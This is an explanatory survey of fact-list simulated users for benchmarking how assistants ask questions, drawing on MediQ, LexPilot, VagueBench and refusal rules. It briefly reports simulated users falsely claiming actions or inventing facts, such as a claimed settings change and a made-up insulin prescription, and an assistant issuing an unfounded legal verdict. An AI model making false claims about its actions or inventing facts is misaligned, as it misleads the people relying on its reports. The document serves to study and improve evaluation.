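# Simulated Users Built from Fact Lists for Evaluating Conversational AI

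## Why evaluators simulate users and give them a fixed list of facts

A simulated user is a language model that plays the person talking to an AI assistant. Evaluators use one to test how well an assistant finds things out in conversation, such as a patient's illness, the key facts in a client's dispute, or the change a customer wants to a booking. In a common design, the simulated user has a fact list, a fixed set of short statements about its case, each stating one piece of information (an atomic fact). It opens with an incomplete message, gives a further fact only when the assistant asks for it, and declines questions it should not answer. Evaluators then check which facts the assistant obtained and whether it reached the right conclusion.

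Ordinary benchmarks cannot test whether an assistant asks for the information it needs, because they provide the whole case at once. *MEDIQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) gives a typical medical exam question about a 40-year-old woman who has trouble falling asleep, little appetite and constant tiredness. The question also mentions her hopelessness, a weight loss of 8.8 lb and her habit of drinking a glass of wine instead of eating, then asks which of four drugs would suit her best. A model that picks the right drug has shown that it can reason from a complete record, but not that it would have asked about the wine.

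Li and colleagues turned such questions into conversations. They split each patient record into an opening statement, which typically gives the patient's age, sex and main complaint, and a remainder of hidden facts, which only the simulated patient sees until the assistant asks for them. At each turn the assistant either asks a question or gives its final answer. Its knowledge after turn *t* is K_t = K_{t−1} ∪ r_t, where r_t is the set of facts in the patient's latest reply. Some subset K* of the record is enough to answer the exam question, and the assistant has to keep asking until its knowledge covers K*. The models of 2024 did badly at this. They never asked anything without an explicit option to ask, and prompting them to ask lowered their accuracy by 11.3% compared with answering from the opening statement alone.

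### People leave out what they do not know matters

A pilot study in *LexPilot* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of legal consultations in Chinese civil law, suggests that people do not describe their cases fully. The researchers chose 50 real court judgments that each depended on two disputed points, and two legal experts marked the key detail for deciding each point. Sixteen undergraduates, eight of them law majors, worked through all 50 cases. For each case, they read the plaintiff's claims and the facts for two minutes, then wrote from memory to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff, asking whether the claims would succeed.

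The students without legal training covered 68.1% of the key details, and the law majors covered 86.6%. Each group wrote 400 messages. The untrained students included both key details in 224 of theirs and neither in 79, while the law majors included both in 317. Length explains little of this gap, since the untrained students' messages were only about a tenth shorter. Both groups had the same memory task, so the gap more likely comes from knowing which facts a court would care about.

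The percentages do not apply directly to real clients. A real plaintiff has lived through the dispute and remembers far more than someone can learn from two minutes of reading, but may also have reasons to keep quiet about parts of it. The study supports the narrower point that people without expertise leave out facts that decide their case, and that even people with some expertise leave out a few.

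Assistants seldom notice that information is missing. Zhang and colleagues gave the incomplete messages to three language models, which pointed out the omission in only 4.2% to 7.3% of their replies and went straight to a verdict in 34.4% to 41.3%. In one case, the writer had taken a sheep from a woman whose flock had eaten his crops. The police mediated and both sides signed a document. She then carried off 500 bundles of his cornstalks, and he asked whether he could sue for their value. The answer depended on whether the document had given her the cornstalks, but he didn't say whether it had. One model replied, "Yes, you can absolutely sue her for the 4,500 RMB loss."

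Newer models do slightly better when the test lets them ask questions. In the main LexPilot experiment, eight of ten models predicted verdicts more accurately after asking a simulated client up to three rounds of questions than they did from the incomplete consultation alone. On average, their agreement with the courts was still about 24% lower than with the complete consultation.

### Why the other party is seldom a person

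*User Simulation for Evaluating Information Access Systems* (Balog and Zhai, 2024) explains why having people play the patient or client works poorly as a routine way to test a system's questioning. Recruiting enough people from the right population is expensive. Participants tire and learn, so each round of testing needs new ones, and even the same person will not behave the same way twice. Evaluators therefore cannot test later systems under the same conditions as earlier ones. Observing real customers using a live product provides more participants but little control over who asks what, and a bad system annoys customers. Developers of telephone dialogue systems had the same complaint much earlier. *A survey of statistical user simulation techniques for reinforcement-learning of dialogue management* (Schatzmann, Weilhammer and colleagues, 2006) adds that the order in which people use competing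 systems can bias their judgments.

Simulated users cost much less than human participants, which matters because a modern benchmark can require thousands of conversations. LexPilot's verdict experiment has 432 cases, ten models and five repeated runs, for a total of 21,600 consultations. Zhang and colleagues paid their undergraduates $560 for 800 single messages, or 70 cents each. *UserProxyBench* (Jain and Sandhu, 2026) compared seven language models in the role of customer across 375 customer-service tasks and put the cost of the simulated customer at between 0.6 and 18 cents for an entire conversation.

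Language models also vary their wording, so two simulated runs won't be identical, but the case and the rules stay the same. *VagueBench*, the test for open-ended requests introduced in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026), is explicitly designed to give the same kind of response to identical questions, whichever assistant asks them.

### From probability tables to role-play

Simulated users are much older than large language models. In 1997 Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini proposed a user that was little more than a table of probabilities. It chose its next action, such as "give the departure city", based only on the system's last action, P(a_u | a_s). Schatzmann, Georgila and Young report in *Quantitative Evaluation of User Simulation Techniques for Spoken Dialogue Systems* that each reply fitted the previous question, but the replies made little sense together. Eckert, Levin and Pieraccini later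 refined the model by giving it one probability of supplying the item the system asked for and another of supplying *n* further items that the system had not requested. These users still changed their goals in mid-conversation and repeated themselves, because their answers did not depend on their earlier ones.

In 2001, Scheffler and Young fixed the simulated user's goal in advance as a table of attributes and values. *Agenda-Based User Simulation for Bootstrapping a POMDP Dialogue System* (Schatzmann, Thomson and colleagues, 2007) describes the best-known successor. Its simulated user starts with constraints (a bar, serving beer, in the centre) and requests (its name, address and phone number), and converts them into a stack of things to get across. Each turn, the user takes one or more items off the top. If the system mishears and offers a wine bar, the user puts a correction on top of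 the stack, so it comes out first. The researchers trained a dialogue system on about 60,000 conversations with this simulator, then tested it with 40 people, who completed 145 of 160 conversations successfully, which suggests that a crude simulated user can be good enough for some purposes.

The fixed goal is a precursor of the fact list, but a major difference is that an agenda-based user volunteers information. In the paper's sample conversation, the system asks only whether the user wants a bar serving beer, and the user confirms this and adds that it should be cheap and in the town centre. That is sensible behaviour for someone booking a table, but it would invalidate a test of whether the system asks the right questions.

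Language models removed most of the work of building simulated users. Rule-based users needed someone to write rules for each domain, and trained ones needed annotated conversations. *In-Context Learning User Simulators for Task-Oriented Dialog Systems* (2023) is an early example of prompting a general-purpose model instead, using a few sample dialogues, the user's goal and the conversation so far. According to Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026) in *A Survey on LLM-based Conversational User Simulation*, the main change that language models brought is that one model can now play users in many domains without task-specific training. Prompted simulators are harder to control, however, and *Reliable LLM-based User Simulator for Task-Oriented Dialogue Systems* (2024) lists hallucinations, repetition and unfinished goals among their weaknesses.

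### How free role-play spoils a test

If an evaluator tells a language model to play a depressed patient without giving it further details, the conversation will probably read well but may still be useless as a test. A fact list helps catch several problems that can make it useless.

The model playing the user may invent facts. In the UserProxyBench experiments, one model playing a phone customer said it was turning off Airplane Mode but didn't do so. An assistant that believes such a statement is misled through no fault of its own. In this case, the log of the phone's settings showed that the statement was false. A simulated medical consultation has no such log, so the evaluator breaks each of the patient's replies into single statements and looks for an entry on the fact list that supports each one. If the patient mentions a family history that isn't on the list, for example, the evaluator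 can tell that the model invented it.

The model may also volunteer facts. Another simulated customer said in its opening message, "I'm John Smith, by the way. My number is 555-123-2002," before the assistant had asked for either. The facts were correct, but the assistant no longer had to collect them. With a list, the evaluator can track which facts are still hidden, compare each reply with the question before it, and flag as premature disclosure any hidden fact disclosed that the question did not call for. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* uses the same tracking to set rules for the simulated user. It releases only the items that a question matches, releases each item once, and gives both items when one question covers two (which city, and for what occasion?).

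Finally, the model playing the user may supply the answer that the assistant should have worked out. This can happen in tests of recommender systems, where the simulated user may be given the target film from the start. *A Multi-Agent Conversational Recommender System* (2024) reports that a simulator given the target film described it in excessive detail, and replaces the title with a few keywords. *Snippet-based Conversational Recommender System* (2024) argues that telling a model not to reveal the answer does not work, so the answer must be kept out of its context. A fact list drawn from a patient record or a court judgment can keep the answer out if whoever prepares it removes the diagnosis or the verdict. A capable model might still infer the diagnosis from the listed symptoms, but if it names the illness, the check for invented facts will catch it because the illness is not on the list.

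None of this prevents the faults. The list gives evaluators something definite to check replies against, which a free role-play lacks.

### Following the rules and behaving like people

A simulated user can pass all of these checks and still behave unlike real patients. Rule fidelity is whether the simulated user follows its instructions, and realism is whether it behaves as real people do in the same situation. Jain and Sandhu state that their score measures only rule fidelity, which they call "contract adherence, not human realism", and they treat the two standards as complementary.

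The standards can conflict. Real callers volunteer information that nobody asked for, so the early probabilistic models had a parameter for it. Evaluators who use a fact-list user that never volunteers anything set that parameter to zero, deliberately giving up some realism to test the assistant's questioning in isolation.

In *Towards User Simulators That Stay On Task And Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) measured a similar trade-off between conveying everything in the brief and writing messages that trained classifiers took for those of real people. General-purpose models prompted to act as users usually covered the brief, but the best of them passed the classifiers' naturalness test in only 10.2% of conversations. Most models fine-tuned on real users' messages sounded far more natural but tended to stray from the task, sometimes ending the conversation before stating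 what they wanted. Gul and colleagues then trained a simulator on both goals at once, and 46.2% of its conversations met both standards, against 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. Their coverage standard is looser than rule fidelity as used here, because it measures whether the simulator conveyed every item, not whether the assistant had to draw it out. The naturalness test picks up phrasing and pace, but would not show whether a simulated client forgets the same things that real clients forget.

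Other work looks at behaviour more than style. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) reviews research that found simulated users too cooperative and often too well informed, and found that changing the simulator changes how successful the same assistant appears. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) compares simulated sessions with the real ones they imitate. In one case, the real user wanted a finished Windows program that could be set up through its own menus, whereas the simulated user helped the assistant debug it. In *ConvApparel*, Meshi, Balog and colleagues use the term "realism gap" for the resulting danger that a system tuned on simulated conversations will fail with actual customers.

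How much the gap matters depends on what the evaluator wants to conclude. To compare how well two assistants question a cooperative client who knows the facts, the evaluator needs simulated users that follow their rules, and unnatural phrasing does little harm. Predicting how either assistant would do with the public also requires simulated users that behave realistically. The assistant that asks better questions could even do worse with the public if its manner puts people off.

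*Disclosure-Gated User Simulation for Companion-Agent Evaluation* (2026) objects to tests that reward an assistant for covering every symptom or every clause, because they assume that the person will answer honestly as soon as they are asked. Real patients and job candidates may have the information but need a reason to share it. When a simulated user reveals the facts on its list in response to any well-aimed question, the test gives the assistant no credit for providing that reason.

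## From a case record to a fact list, and from a question to an answer

A simulated user with a fact list can disclose only what is on the list, so most of the work of building one happens before any conversation starts. The evaluator splits a complete case record into atomic facts, chooses part of the record as the opening statement, and marks which hidden facts the correct answer depends on. People then check the list against the record. Language models now do much of this preparation, and any mistake they make in a list recurs in every conversation that uses it.

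### One dispute, from record to list

*INFOGATHERER* (2026) tests a method for choosing which questions to ask a patient or a legal client. In one legal case, the opening statement says that a homeowner wants compensation for damage caused by a neighbour's trees, and asks what kinds of orders the court may make. The simulated client knows two further facts, one about the position of the properties and one about an arborist's report on the roots. The correct answer is section 9 of the Trees Act 2006 of New South Wales, Australia.

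Two hidden facts are too few to show how a list works, so the version below adds four illustrative ones.

- k_0 (opening statement): A homeowner wants compensation for damage from a neighbour's trees and asks what the court can order.
- k_1 (published): The two properties are residential lots next to each other.
- k_2 (published): An arborist's report blames roots from the neighbour's eucalyptus trees for cracks in the driveway and damage to the stormwater pipes.
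- k_3 (illustrative): Both properties are in New South Wales.
- k_4 (illustrative): The homeowner wrote to the neighbour about the roots in March and got no reply.
- k_5 (illustrative): A plumber has quoted $6,400 to replace the pipes.
- k_6 (illustrative): The trees have not injured anyone.

The labels follow Li and colleagues' notation for MediQ. The whole record is K = {k_0, k_1, …, k_6}, and the assistant's knowledge starts as K_0 = {k_0}. Each reply r_t can add to that knowledge but never removes anything from it. If the assistant first asks whether anyone has been hurt, r_1 = {k_6} and K_1 = {k_0, k_6}. If it then asks how old the trees are, no fact in the list answers it, so r_2 is empty and K_2 = K_1. Asking about injuries again also adds nothing, because K_2 already contains k_6.

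Li and colleagues write the finishing condition as K_t = K*, where K_t is the set of facts the assistant knows and K* is the set the answer needs. Taken literally, this condition would exclude an assistant that had learned even one extra fact. The sensible reading is K* ⊆ K_t, meaning that the assistant knows every fact the answer needs and perhaps others.

### Which facts the answer needs

K* depends on both the question and the record. The Trees Act lets landowners seek orders about trees on adjoining land, so the homeowner's question needs k_1. It also needs k_3, because choosing a New South Wales statute requires knowing that the properties are there. Neither published fact gives the location. The eucalyptus trees suggest Australia, and the answer options shown to the assistant may settle the location, but then the assistant has learned it from the options and not from the client. If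 the homeowner had asked whether the court would order the neighbour to pay, K* would also include the arborist's report and probably the unanswered letter.

The medical example in *INFOGATHERER* has the opposite fault. A 62-year-old man in intensive care has a catheter measuring the pressures in the right side of his heart, and the question is what the normal values are for the right ventricle. The hidden facts are that all his pressures are normal and that one of them, the pulmonary wedge pressure, is 10 mmHg. The answer, 25/5 mmHg, is textbook knowledge, so K* contains nothing beyond the opening statement and an assistant does just as well without asking questions. Both examples would fail a simple check in which someone reads the opening statement and the list and writes down which facts lead to the answer.

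Many benchmarks do not mark K* fact by fact. Li and colleagues use final-answer accuracy and the number of questions as proxies for good questioning. They also compare how well a model answers with different amounts of the record, which shows roughly how much the hidden facts improve accuracy. On 140 dermatology cases, GPT-3.5 answered 29.3% correctly when it saw only the question and options, 53.6% with the opening statement and 82.1% with the full record. On the medical exam questions, the corresponding scores were 36.7%, 45.6% and 55.8%. Perfect questioning could therefore have raised the model's accuracy by about 28 points on the dermatology cases but only about 10 on the exam questions, so the exam questions leave less room to tell good questioners from bad ones.

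Gong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Dialogue That Heals*, made a similar comparison for MAQuE, a benchmark of 3,000 simulated patients. They had GPT-5 make every diagnosis, whichever model had asked the questions, so that a model's own diagnostic skill could not make up for weak questioning. GPT-5 was right in 40.4% of cases when it saw only the patient's main complaint and in 85.2% when it saw the full profile. The hidden facts clearly matter in this benchmark as a whole, but the figures do not show which facts matter in each case.

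LexPilot comes closest to marking K* directly. Some Chinese civil judgments name the central issues in dispute. Zhang and colleagues took these issues from the court's reasoning and matched each one to the relevant details in the court's statement of facts. They call the full set of these details F_c and the ones the client has already mentioned F_p. The assistant has to draw out the missing details, E_m = F_c \ F_p.

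They also tested whether these details matter. For every case, three models each produced two sets of three-round dialogues, one that recovered the missing details and one that asked about other things. The models had the key details while they wrote the questions, so the test measures how much the details help, not whether the models would have found them. Each model then predicted the verdicts from the dialogue alone, and the researchers scored its agreement with the court on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.431 without asking anything, 0.557 after the dialogues that recovered the details and 0.386 after the others. The other two models followed the same pattern. All three still did worse than with a complete consultation, where Claude Opus 5 scored 0.646. Some of what decides a case may therefore lie outside the marked details, though the difference in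 format could also explain part of the gap.

### Exam questions, court judgments and real requests

Exam questions are the easiest records to use because each comes with a correct answer and is written to contain enough information to reach it. For *INFOGATHERER*, a language model reads the exam text one sentence at a time and writes down only the facts that the sentence strictly implies. The researchers built 1,273 medical cases and 211 legal ones this way, with the legal cases drawn from questions in the style of the American bar exam. Another language model then removed legal examples that were wrong or incomplete. Gong and colleagues used GPT-4o to convert cases from exams, question banks and medical journals to one format and split them into "atomic information units". Because these sources had few cases in some specialties, the team added synthetic patients to cover 21 medical departments.

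An exam question describes a case from the professional's point of view. The man in intensive care could hardly know his wedge pressure, but a simulated patient with that fact on its list will report it when asked. MediQ prompts the assistant to consider asking about test and examination results. This setup is reasonable if the simulated user represents both the patient and the medical file, but it tests something different from questioning a person who knows only how they feel.

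Court judgments describe real events and record what the court decided about them. For LexPilot, the language model DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash extracted the disputed points and key details, and two experts with master's degrees in law checked them. When the model had picked the wrong facts, the experts replaced them with facts from the judgment. They also compared each incomplete consultation with the court's reasoning to make sure the remaining facts were not enough to support a conclusion. LexPilot's human check is the fullest reported among the benchmarks compared here, but each expert spent only 12 hours on 216 judgments, or just over three minutes for a judgment and its two consultations.

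The court settles the facts in a judgment after both sides have presented evidence and challenged each other's, so the simulated client speaks from an account that a judge has already cleaned up, whereas a real plaintiff would be wrong about some facts and unaware of others. Zhang and colleagues also kept only judgments that stated the disputed points explicitly, had no counterclaim and set out the facts at moderate length, which leaves out the messiest disputes.

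LexPilot also handles the opening differently. Its incomplete consultations are short conversations, averaging about six turns, in which the client has answered some of a lawyer's questions without mentioning the key details. The assistant under test takes over from there and has to notice what is missing, even though the conversation may look nearly finished.

For the third kind of source, real requests to a commercial AI assistant, the evaluator removes information from a complete message. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* describes VagueBench, which its researchers built from more than 100,000 such requests. They looked for wording that shows what the user wants done, such as the verb "summarize", and how, such as a length or a focus. A request to summarize an article in five bullet points about its economic implications contains one intent and two details. One incomplete version replaces the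 intent with "work on this article" and keeps the length and focus. A vaguer version removes the details as well. On average, the first kind keeps 77.0% of the information in the original request and the second keeps 18.7%.

Two runs of one language model marked up each request, and a different model settled their disagreements. As a check, two graduate students and the model each marked up the same 50 requests from scratch. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement corrected for chance, was 0.87 between the students and 0.83 and 0.81 between the model and each student. The model therefore agreed with each student nearly as well as the students agreed with each other, at least on requests that spelled everything out.

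Only 4,930 of the original messages, about 5%, passed the filters. The others were too short, unsafe, dependent on an earlier conversation, or too sparse to remove anything from. VagueBench therefore hides details that real users chose to state. People who write vague messages may not have the missing details ready, and some will only find out what they want when they see the options.

### How small a fact should be

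The prompt that splits the records in MediQ requires each statement to be the smallest possible unit of information and to make sense by itself, and these two requirements conflict. Several of the ten statements in the sample list for the woman with insomnia hold two pieces of information. One is that she has grown irritable and hopeless, and another is that her concentration and her interest in work have declined. A doctor who asks only about irritability also learns about the hopelessness, which is the stronger sign of depression.

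Splitting can also lose the connection between facts. The original text says that the woman lost weight because her appetite had gone, but the list gives the weight loss without the reason. A doctor would interpret unexplained weight loss differently, and the assistant may need to ask another question to recover the connection.

The homeowner's k_2 holds at least three facts. An assistant that asks what the roots have damaged would also learn that an expert has confirmed the cause, without thinking to ask for evidence. A finer version would read:

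- k_2a: Roots from the neighbour's eucalyptus trees cracked the homeowner's driveway.
- k_2b: Roots from the neighbour's eucalyptus trees damaged the homeowner's stormwater pipes.
- k_2c: An arborist's report blames the neighbour's eucalyptus roots for the damage to the homeowner's property.

The statements repeat some details so that each can be understood on its own. Splitting them further, with separate statements for the species of tree or the existence of the report, would mostly add questions that no sensible lawyer would ask.

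The size of the facts also changes the scores. Gong and colleagues measure coverage, the share of a patient's facts that the assistant obtains. An assistant that learns everything in k_1 and k_2 has covered two of the homeowner's six hidden facts, or 33%. After the split, the same knowledge covers four of eight, or 50%. VagueBench's count of units recovered per question has the same problem. Such scores are useful for comparing assistants on the same list, but not for comparing results across benchmarks.

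Limits on each reply add to the effect. MediQ's simulated patient may select at most two statements per question, and MAQuE's at most three, while VagueBench's simulated user gives every fact that matches the question. If the assistant asks what the roots have damaged and how the homeowner knows, the full answer needs three of the finer facts. Under MediQ's limit, the simulated user would leave out one of them, even though the assistant asked for it.

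### "The patient denies it" and "the record does not say"

Four of the ten statements about the woman with insomnia are negative. She denies feeling anxious in bed, denies thoughts of suicide or death, has no significant medical history and takes no medication. If the assistant asks about suicide, the simulated patient has a fact to select, and the assistant can rule something out. If the assistant asks whether depression runs in her family, no fact on the list answers the question. The simulated patient should then reply that she cannot answer, which should leave the assistant as uncertain as before.

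If the record doesn't mention a family history of depression, a language model playing the patient can easily reply that nobody in her family has been depressed. The reply sounds natural, but it gives the assistant evidence that isn't in the record. Broad denials make it harder to separate what the record denies from what it doesn't mention. "No significant past medical history" presumably rules out diabetes, but MediQ's prompt forbids inference, so the safest reply to a question about diabetes is to repeat the broad statement and let the assistant draw the conclusion.

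Benchmarks differ in how the simulated user responds when the record does not answer a question. MediQ uses a fixed reply: "The patient cannot answer this question, please do not ask this question again." LexPilot prompts its simulated client not to deny that something happened merely because the record does not mention it. If the record answers only part of a question, the client should give that part and say that the rest is unclear. VagueBench draws a reply at random from a small set. Some of these replies, such as "I'm not sure about that", leave the question open, but others amount to an answer. For example, a user who replies "no particular preference" when asked about price is telling the assistant to ignore price, although the original request did not mention it.

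A truthful "cannot answer" can also lower the assistant's accuracy. Li and colleagues found that assistants tended to repeat questions, especially when the record did not contain the answer. Removing the unanswerable questions and their replies from the transcript raised GPT-3.5's accuracy by about two percentage points. The assistant's poor questions caused part of the loss, but the records contributed too. Someone reading a complete exam question can often assume that there is no relevant family history if none is mentioned, because the writer would have included it, but a patient who says she cannot answer does not give that impression.

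The evaluator can fix some of this when preparing the list, by working through the questions a competent professional would ask and adding a denial wherever the record supports one. The homeowner's k_6 is one such denial. Without it, the simulated client would have to say it did not know whether a falling branch had ever hurt anyone, which is an odd thing for a homeowner not to know. The simulated user's refusal rules determine how it should decline the remaining questions.

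### Three ways to answer from a record

Once the list is ready, the simulated user has to answer questions. Li and colleagues compared three designs for this, all with GPT-3.5 as the patient.

In the Direct design, the model receives the patient's record as a paragraph, followed by the question and a request to answer it from the context. The prompt doesn't explain how a patient should reply. When asked whether the patient had had similar episodes before, the model said only "Yes", although the record gave two episodes in five years. It also invented facts, in one case by adopting a suggestion in the question. When asked about recent changes in medication, especially for diabetes, it replied, "I started taking insulin last week for my diabetes," although the record said that the patient took no medication.

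The Instruct design keeps the paragraph and adds rules requiring the model to be truthful, answer only what the question asks, avoid analysis and inference, and say that the patient cannot answer when the paragraph lacks the information. The model still drew inferences and sometimes lost track of its role. When a doctor asked about unusual bruising, the model replied that the patient's easy bruising made it "important to ask the patient" whether she had noticed any. The same reply mentioned similar problems in her family, which the doctor had not asked about.

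Fact-Select replaces the paragraph with the numbered list of atomic facts. The model picks at most two statements that answer the question and repeats them without comment. Li and colleagues used this design in all their later experiments because its replies were much more faithful to the record than those of the other two. The model no longer has to compose an answer, so it has far fewer opportunities to invent or infer something. However, the software doesn't force it to copy a statement exactly, and it can still choose the wrong one. In the sample exchange, the doctor asks what time the woman usually goes to bed, and the model replies that she "goes to bed early at night but is unable to fall asleep". The record gives no time, so a stricter simulated patient would have declined to answer.

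Fact-Select has two variants. In Fact-FP, the model recites the matching statements and then rewrites them in the first person. This sounds more like a patient, and an evaluator can compare the two versions because both are in the output. In Fact-Classify, the model judges in a separate call whether each fact answers the question, and the reply consists of every fact that does so in its judgment. The model writes no sentences of its own, so it cannot invent any. This method takes one call per fact at every turn. With ten facts and ten questions, that is 100 calls, compared with ten for Fact-Select.

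Suppose the assistant asks the homeowner, "What makes you think the roots caused the damage?" For each design, the table shows one example of a fault it would still allow, using the original list, in which k_2 is not split.

| Design | What the model works from | A fault that remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | The whole record as text | "My plumber pulled roots out of the pipe." The record has a plumber's quote but no such discovery. |
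| Instruct | The whole record, with rules | "The arborist blames the roots, so my neighbour has to pay." The second half is a legal conclusion. |
| Fact-Select | The numbered list | It returns k_2 and also k_4, the letter to the neighbour, which is about the roots but is not evidence. |
| Fact-FP | The numbered list, then its own selection | It selects k_2 correctly but mentions the $6,400 quote while rewriting. |
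| Fact-Classify | One fact at a time | It accepts k_5 because a repair quote, judged alone, seems related to damage. |

### Selecting first and writing second

The fault in the Fact-FP row occurs because the model still has the whole list in its input while it rewrites. A stricter arrangement uses two calls. The first receives the question and the list and returns only the identifiers of the matching facts. Ordinary software looks up those facts and passes them, with the question, to a second call that writes the reply. The second call cannot leak the repair quote because the quote is not in its input.

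With the finer list, the selecting call receives the question about what makes the homeowner blame the roots, together with k_1, k_2a, k_2b, k_2c and k_3 to k_6, and returns "2c". The software retrieves the statement about the arborist's report, and the writing call turns it into something like "I had an arborist look at it, and the report says it was the roots from next door's eucalyptus trees." The software records r_1 = {k_2c} and K_1 = {k_0, k_2c}. The details of the driveway and the pipes remain hidden until the assistant asks what the roots have damaged.

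Even this reply contains a small invention, that the homeowner commissioned the report. The list records only that a report exists. The neighbour or the council might have commissioned it, and the difference could well matter to a lawyer. Showing the writing model a single fact stops it from disclosing the others, but does not stop it from adding details to that fact. Also instructing the model to keep the meaning unchanged will help, as will checking the finished reply against k_2c.

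The remaining errors mostly come from the selecting call. If it misses a fact the question clearly asks for, the homeowner will appear not to know something on the list, and the evaluation will count the missing fact against the assistant. If it selects too much, the assistant gets facts it did not ask for. Follow-up questions are a particular problem because a question like "How long has that been going on?" makes no sense without the previous turn, and MediQ's sample prompts give the patient model only the latest question. MediQ tells the assistant to ask one specific, bite-sized question at a time, but such a question may still depend on earlier turns. LexPilot's simulated client sees the conversation so far, which suits ordinary speech better.

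Simulated users still commonly select facts and write the reply in a single model call. VagueBench's simulated user has a table that lists trigger words and a prepared reply for each hidden item. For the initial request "Palo Alto Japanese food", one row pairs questions about the occasion with the reply "business dining". The model matches questions by meaning, so asking roughly how much the user wants to spend will reveal the budget even if the question does not use that word. The same call does the matching and replying, and its prompt also contains the user's complete request. The prepared replies leave little room for invention, but only an instruction keeps the model from revealing more than the question asked for. LexPilot's client could also reveal too much, because its prompt contains all the key facts.

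MAQuE's simulated patient selects up to three relevant facts per turn and builds its reply from them, which Gong and colleagues say makes the replies more factual and relevant. The patient then deliberately rewords the facts in vague or colloquial language, and sometimes misremembers when a symptom began, misunderstands a question with several parts, or lets worry or frustration colour the answer. These changes make the patient more realistic but less faithful to the fact list. An evaluator who finds a wrong date in a reply cannot tell from the text alone whether the software introduced the error by design or the model made it up. Recording the identifiers of the selected facts and any deliberate distortions would let the evaluator tell which happened.

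Identifiers also make it easier to track what the assistant has been told. Without them, a person or a model has to read each reply and decide which facts it disclosed. VagueBench uses a language model for this. On 50 turns, that model agreed with two human readers at kappas of 0.80 and 0.79, while the readers agreed with each other at 0.84. Agreement was good, but some disclosures are evidently hard to classify even for people. With identifiers, the software can immediately record which facts the selecting call chose, but the writing call may not have conveyed them. If the homeowner's reply says only that "someone looked into it", the log will still list the arborist's report as disclosed.

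## Rules for what the simulated user refuses to answer

Many questions match no fact on the list, match many facts at once, or ask for something a patient or client could not know, such as the correct diagnosis. Refusal rules specify how the simulated user handles each kind. Because assistants earn credit for the facts they obtain, these rules also determine which questioning habits score well, so two benchmarks that look alike can reward opposite habits.

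*REQELICITGYM* (Jin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) sets out three principles that most of the rules follow. The benchmark uses 101 website projects to test how well a language model interviews clients. The simulated client reveals only the requirements that annotators wrote down for it (groundedness), offers none of them unasked (passive response), and follows the conversation so that its replies stay consistent (context awareness).

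### Questions the list does not answer

The simplest rule is to refuse with a fixed sentence. *ATPO* (Cao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) trains medical assistants by having them question a simulated patient. If no atomic fact directly answers the question, the patient must reply with exactly "The patient cannot answer this question." A fixed sentence cannot contain an invented symptom or a hint. The similar reply in MediQ also asks the doctor not to repeat the question, a request that *ATPO* leaves out.

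In *ASKTOACT* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2025), the simulated user wants a task done with software tools but has left out some details the tools need. It refuses more politely, by saying "I do not know the answer. Please feel free to ask me other questions."

Other benchmarks use refusals that give the assistant more information. The website client in ReqElicitGym must "politely indicate" that it does not care about an irrelevant question. This works for websites because the annotators meant the list to cover everything the client wants. If the list includes no preference about the menu's position, the interviewer can put the menu anywhere. The same answer would be false in a medical or legal case. For example, a homeowner may not know whether the council protects a tree, but would almost certainly care.

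*MultiVerse* (Yang, Gun and colleagues, 2026) lets the simulated user choose between not knowing, not caring and not wishing to say. In this benchmark, an assistant runs errands across simulated versions of 35 services, such as Gmail and Slack, with a few details known only to the user. If the assistant asks for an email's subject line and the user has no information about it, a suitable reply is "I don't care", which leaves the assistant free to write its own. If it asks whether to call Jane Doe or Jane Austen and the user knows only "Jane", the reply is "I don't know", and the assistant must still work out which Jane to call. The distinction is useful, but a language model chooses the reply, so the same gap in the fact list could produce a different reply on another run.

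In MultiVerse, the simulated user also has a reason to refuse that doesn't apply in a medical interview. Much of the missing information is in the user's own email, calendar or files, and the assistant is supposed to look there, so a user who supplied it would be doing part of the assistant's task.

A simulated user can also refuse too much. *ARGUS* (Zheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) builds simulated customers for shops, airlines and travel bookings, and scores each conversation on twelve pass-or-fail criteria. A customer fails one of these if it pretends not to know something that is in its scenario and that it should have answered. Any test of refusals needs a criterion like this, because a user that answered "I don't know" to every question would pass a test that only checked for leaked facts.

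Refusals affect assistants in training as well as in tests. As Cao and colleagues trained their assistants, the share of the assistants' questions that received a usable reply rose steadily. The assistants may have learned to ask better questions, or they may have learned which details exam writers tend to include in a case.

### Requests for everything

A manipulative question is one framed to get more information than a proper question would, such as "Tell me anything that might be relevant." An assistant can ask this without knowing any medicine or law. If the simulated user complied, one message would reveal every fact on its list, and the test would measure only whether the assistant thought to send it.

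The simulated user in MultiVerse reveals no facts in response to vague prompts such as "can you tell me more" or "what do you think". If the assistant asks, "Can you help me with this?", the user may reply, "I don't wish to provide any information", which is an odd thing to say to one's own assistant. Replying "What do you need to know?" would also reveal no facts and would sound more like a person.

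It is harder to decide when a question is too broad. In one of AskToAct's training dialogues, a user wants to catch up on the latest news. The assistant asks, "Could you tell me what you're interested in?" and the user replies that they don't have that information. When the assistant asks which topic the news should cover, the user says "technology". Zhang and colleagues made the first question imprecise on purpose, to teach the assistant to correct itself, but most people would have understood it and answered. Doctors often begin with an open question on purpose, so a strict rule against broad questions would penalise good openings as well as lazy ones.

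VagueBench takes a middle course. Its user releases only the item that a question precisely matches, even if the question comes close to several others. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* gives an example in which the assistant asks a diner whether there are "any requirements for your meal", and the user reveals only the occasion. A real diner with a budget and a preferred part of town would probably mention those too. The rule limits how much a broad question can reveal, but which item it reveals is somewhat arbitrary.

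Broad requests can also get past rules written for other purposes. AskToAct's simulated user checks three conditions in order. It refuses if the assistant has asked for several things, says it does not know if the task description lacks the answer, and otherwise gives the answer verbatim from the description. "What was your original request, in full?" is a single question that the description answers, so the rules, read literally, would let the user recite the whole task. A cap on the number of facts per reply, like the limit of two in MediQ or three in MAQuE, would close this gap without requiring a definition of a broad question.

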